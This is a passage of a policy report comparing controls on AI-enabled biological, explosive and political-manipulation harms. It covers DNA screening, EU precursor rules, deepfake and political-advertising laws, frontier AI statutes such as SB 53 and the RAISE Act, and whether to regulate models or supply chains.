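National rules can have effects abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign supplier that wants their business has to meet American standards, and may find it simpler to screen all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They also warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly written law could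 protect the large suppliers from competition.

### Whether screening is worth its cost

No one has measured how many attacks screening has prevented, because such attacks are very rare and a person who expects a refusal may never place an order. Economists can instead calculate an expected benefit by multiplying the estimated chance of an attack by its damage and by the share of attacks screening would stop. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent.

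That ratio depends on the estimated risk of an attack. If the true risk were a tenth of the estimate and nothing else changed, the benefit would fall to 35p for each £1. Forecasters' estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten, so the case for screening is stronger if screening is cheap, which is why free software matters.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set measurable targets. By 2030, they want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily, so a law that stopped every attacker could still fall short of their goals.

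### Nine measures and the control of biological data

RAND's August 2026 plan against AI-enabled biological attacks, led by Steph Guerra, makes nine non-binding recommendations. According to Owens, the recommended measures aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse early, and deter people from trying. RAND argues for using several measures together because one may stop a person who gets past another.

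The plan counts preparing for epidemics as deterrence. If a country can detect an outbreak quickly and produce vaccines, an attacker has less to gain from starting one. This should do more to deter a government that weighs risks against benefits than a person who wants to cause harm whatever the consequences. Good preparation would limit the damage such a person could do, but it would not prevent the attempt.

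The most contested part of the plan is tiered access to biological data. Biologists normally publish their data for anyone to use, and developers train biological design tools on it. Under tiered access, most data would stay open, but only vetted scientists could use the small part most useful for making weapons. A developer could then train a public model without that part.

Filtering has worked for small chatbots, but it may not work for models trained on genomes. Tiered access also does more to protect data that scientists have yet to collect than data people have already downloaded.

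The main objection to requiring approval for access to restricted data is that it would slow science. If 10,000 scientists each had to wait two weeks for approval, they would wait about 385 years in total. Most would do other work in the meantime, but some projects would never start. If only 100 scientists wanted the restricted data, the total would be under four years. How much the rule would slow science therefore depends mostly on how much data it covers, and people who want to be safe will tend to restrict too much.

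EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) also argues that limits on access to the tools themselves should be in proportion to the risk, because the tools could greatly improve vaccines, farming and medicine.

### Ingredients for explosives

A bomb-maker can find instructions in many places, so the EU regulates the chemicals used to make explosives, called *explosives precursors*. Since February 2021, Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from buying the most dangerous precursors without a licence from their country. Businesses can still buy them, but sellers must check what the business does and how it plans to use the chemical. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours.

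The regulation is binding throughout the EU and applies whether a buyer got instructions from a chatbot, a book or a friend. An EU advisory committee recommends a similar approach to DNA, licensing the people who may receive biological products of concern, as governments do for the ingredients of illegal drugs (EESC, 2026).

The evidence that the controls help is weak. In the regulation's preamble, the institutions that wrote it credit an earlier version from 2013 with reducing the threat, but this is their own opinion. Attacks are too few and too variable for their numbers to show whether the controls work. Reports from shops would be better evidence if governments published how many led to the discovery of a plot.

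In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites that store dangerous chemicals to follow security plans, accept inspections and have people with access checked against a list of suspected terrorists. The programme lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. The government could then advise these sites but could no longer require them to follow the advice.

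The programme aimed to prevent theft and sabotage at factories and warehouses, so it would not have affected someone who bought ingredients in a shop. Its lapse is also a poor test of its value. Companies had already paid for fences and cameras and had little reason to remove them, so security may decline slowly. And attacks with stolen chemicals are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

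### European rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These conditions exclude most of the persuasion researchers have measured. A chatbot that gives a voter a long list of arguments has not necessarily deceived anyone, even if some of its claims are wrong. The regulator would also have to show that the voter's changed opinion was a significant harm, which is difficult when the voter is free to support either side. The ban applies much more clearly to a chatbot that impersonates a voter's friend.

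The act's labelling duties began to apply in August 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for obvious satire and art. Publishers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Honest campaigners will probably comply, but a covert operation already hides its identity and has little reason to label its posts. Labels may also have little effect when they are used, since in experiments a plain label did little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

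A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label and information about who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular groups. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for online targeting, and may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or ethnic origin. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertisements in the three months before an election.

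Google and Meta responded to this regulation by no longer carrying political advertising in the EU from autumn 2025, saying that the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. This was probably not the intended effect. Their withdrawal removed an easy route for paid manipulation, but also a cheap way for small parties and new candidates, who can't count on news coverage, to reach voters. It doesn't affect unpaid posts by fake accounts, which most of the influence operations in Anthropic's records used.

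The Digital Services Act covers AI-written political posts on the largest platforms by requiring those companies to assess and reduce risks to elections, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The European Commission opened an investigation of TikTok 11 days after Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential vote. Platforms can look for groups of accounts that act together, without having to prove that AI wrote a post or that the post changed anybody's mind.

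### American deepfake laws and free speech

By 2025 more than half of US states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Most require a label, and a few ban deceptive deepfakes close to an election. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech, including much that is false. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more than necessary.

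In 2024, California went further than most states in regulating materially deceptive election content. One law let people sue over it, and another required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI voice to make a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged the laws, and X and other companies joined the litigation. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of the first law in October 2024, writing that it acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He ruled against both laws in August 2025.

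The two laws failed for different reasons. The law on deceptive content violated the First Amendment because it also covered satire and criticism, and California had narrower options, such as correcting false claims. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A state could avoid the Section 230 problem by regulating only the people who make deepfakes, but its law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

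Rules about how a message reaches people can be easier to defend than rules about what it says. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed the next month that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices. It later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025, even though his role was known and the call had been recorded.

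Nobody has shown that deepfake laws change how people vote or how many deepfakes they see. Most of these laws permit AI-generated advertisements with a label, so campaign groups' heavy spending on such advertisements in 2026 does not mean the laws failed.

### What three laws require of AI developers

The EU, California and New York now regulate the developers of the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding, so a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

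Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The biggest companies already had frameworks, but SB 53 lets California fine a company for violating its own framework.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
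| Main duties apply to | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with revenue over $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | Similar large developers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
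| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Companies following the code should consider whether a model makes chemical or biological attacks easier and whether it makes them worse, so the code covers both novices and experts. SB 53 focuses on disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that people can already find in a similar form without an AI model. This exclusion puts something close to the idea of uplift into law, and gives companies a legal basis for arguing that dangerous advice was already online.

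None of the three lists conventional explosives as a separate category. The EU code also requires companies to look for other risks to public safety, which could include bomb-making. SB 53's main definition would probably not cover a chatbot that helped somebody plan an ordinary bombing, because the law's weapons category covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The EU can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but the order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Neither state law requires a licence before release or sets a maximum level of danger.

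It is too early to know whether these laws reduce harm. California must begin publishing anonymous summaries of incident reports in 2027. These should provide some evidence, but perhaps little about misuse, because SB 53 defines an incident mainly as actual harm, theft of a model or loss of control over it. A company that catches someone seeking help with a weapon and bans them would probably not have to report it, so the five biological projects that Anthropic disclosed might never have appeared in California's summaries.

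### Bills in Congress and voluntary declarations

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

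Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

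A power to block models could cover any of the three harms, depending on how the regulator defined danger. Weapons would be easier to cover, since tests for weapons knowledge already exist and few people defend a right to such help. A government that blocked a model for being too persuasive would face the same free-speech objections as California, and people could suspect it of protecting itself from criticism. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability seems better suited to an AI agent that does damage on its own than to a chatbot that answers an attacker's question.

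In October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary declaration. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards, including for biological risks. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that the accord largely leaves companies to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

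On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A person banned by one company can move to another, so sharing alerts could still help, but only if companies send them promptly and the others act on them.

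### Control the model or everything around it

Specialists disagree about where governments should focus. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses move between species and uses AI in bioengineering, argues that defence should rest mainly on the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. He accepts that AI makes some dangerous work easier, but doubts that stronger chatbot safeguards or slower AI development would do much to prevent it. He thinks that the most important tools for biological design are specialised models, and that attackers cannot make a virus without the biology supply chain.

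Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and says more money should go to vaccines and hospital preparedness. These also help against natural epidemics, so they would be worth having even if AI added no risk. But they don't start to work until people have fallen ill.

Controls on the model can stop a project before anyone orders anything. A few companies run the most capable systems, so one improved classifier can guard against misuse by millions of users. Model controls may also be the only outside obstacle for a scientist who already has a well-equipped laboratory. Most of the researchers in Anthropic's biological cases were in that position, and a check on their employers would have found real institutions. But model controls lose much of their value once a similar model is available to download,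 whereas a DNA supplier can refuse an order no matter which model was used to design the sequence.

Using both model safeguards and controls on materials makes sense if they stop different people. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack, model safeguards stop half of them and controls on materials stop 80 per cent. If the two measures work independently, ten people get through. But the most skilled attackers are likely to get past both. If all 20 people who get past the controls on materials can also get past the model safeguards, the safeguards add nothing. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by testing each measure separately.

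Panjabi, who led biosecurity policy in President Biden's White House, thinks governments should decide in advance what evidence would make them act. For example, if somebody without advanced training used AI to solve laboratory problems that once required an expert, governments should require independent testing of models before release. If AI greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience, they should expand screening at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. Governments would then avoid arguing about the size of the risk during a crisis. But somebody has to look for the evidence, and trials like Active Site's are slow and rare.

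The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends spending both on safeguards for AI models and on measures outside them, such as disease surveillance and medical treatments. Budgets are limited, and this recommendation leaves open which should come first. For explosives, the case for controlling ingredients is stronger than the case for AI safeguards, because the instructions were public long before chatbots.

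Governments can limit weapons by restricting their ingredients. The closest equivalent for political manipulation is restricting access to an audience. Platforms control that access, and they can remove networks of fake accounts without judging anyone's opinions. Removing accounts does not work when the manipulator owns the AI assistant that people consult. Regulators would then have to examine how the assistant answers political questions, and a government with that power may be tempted to influence the answers itself.
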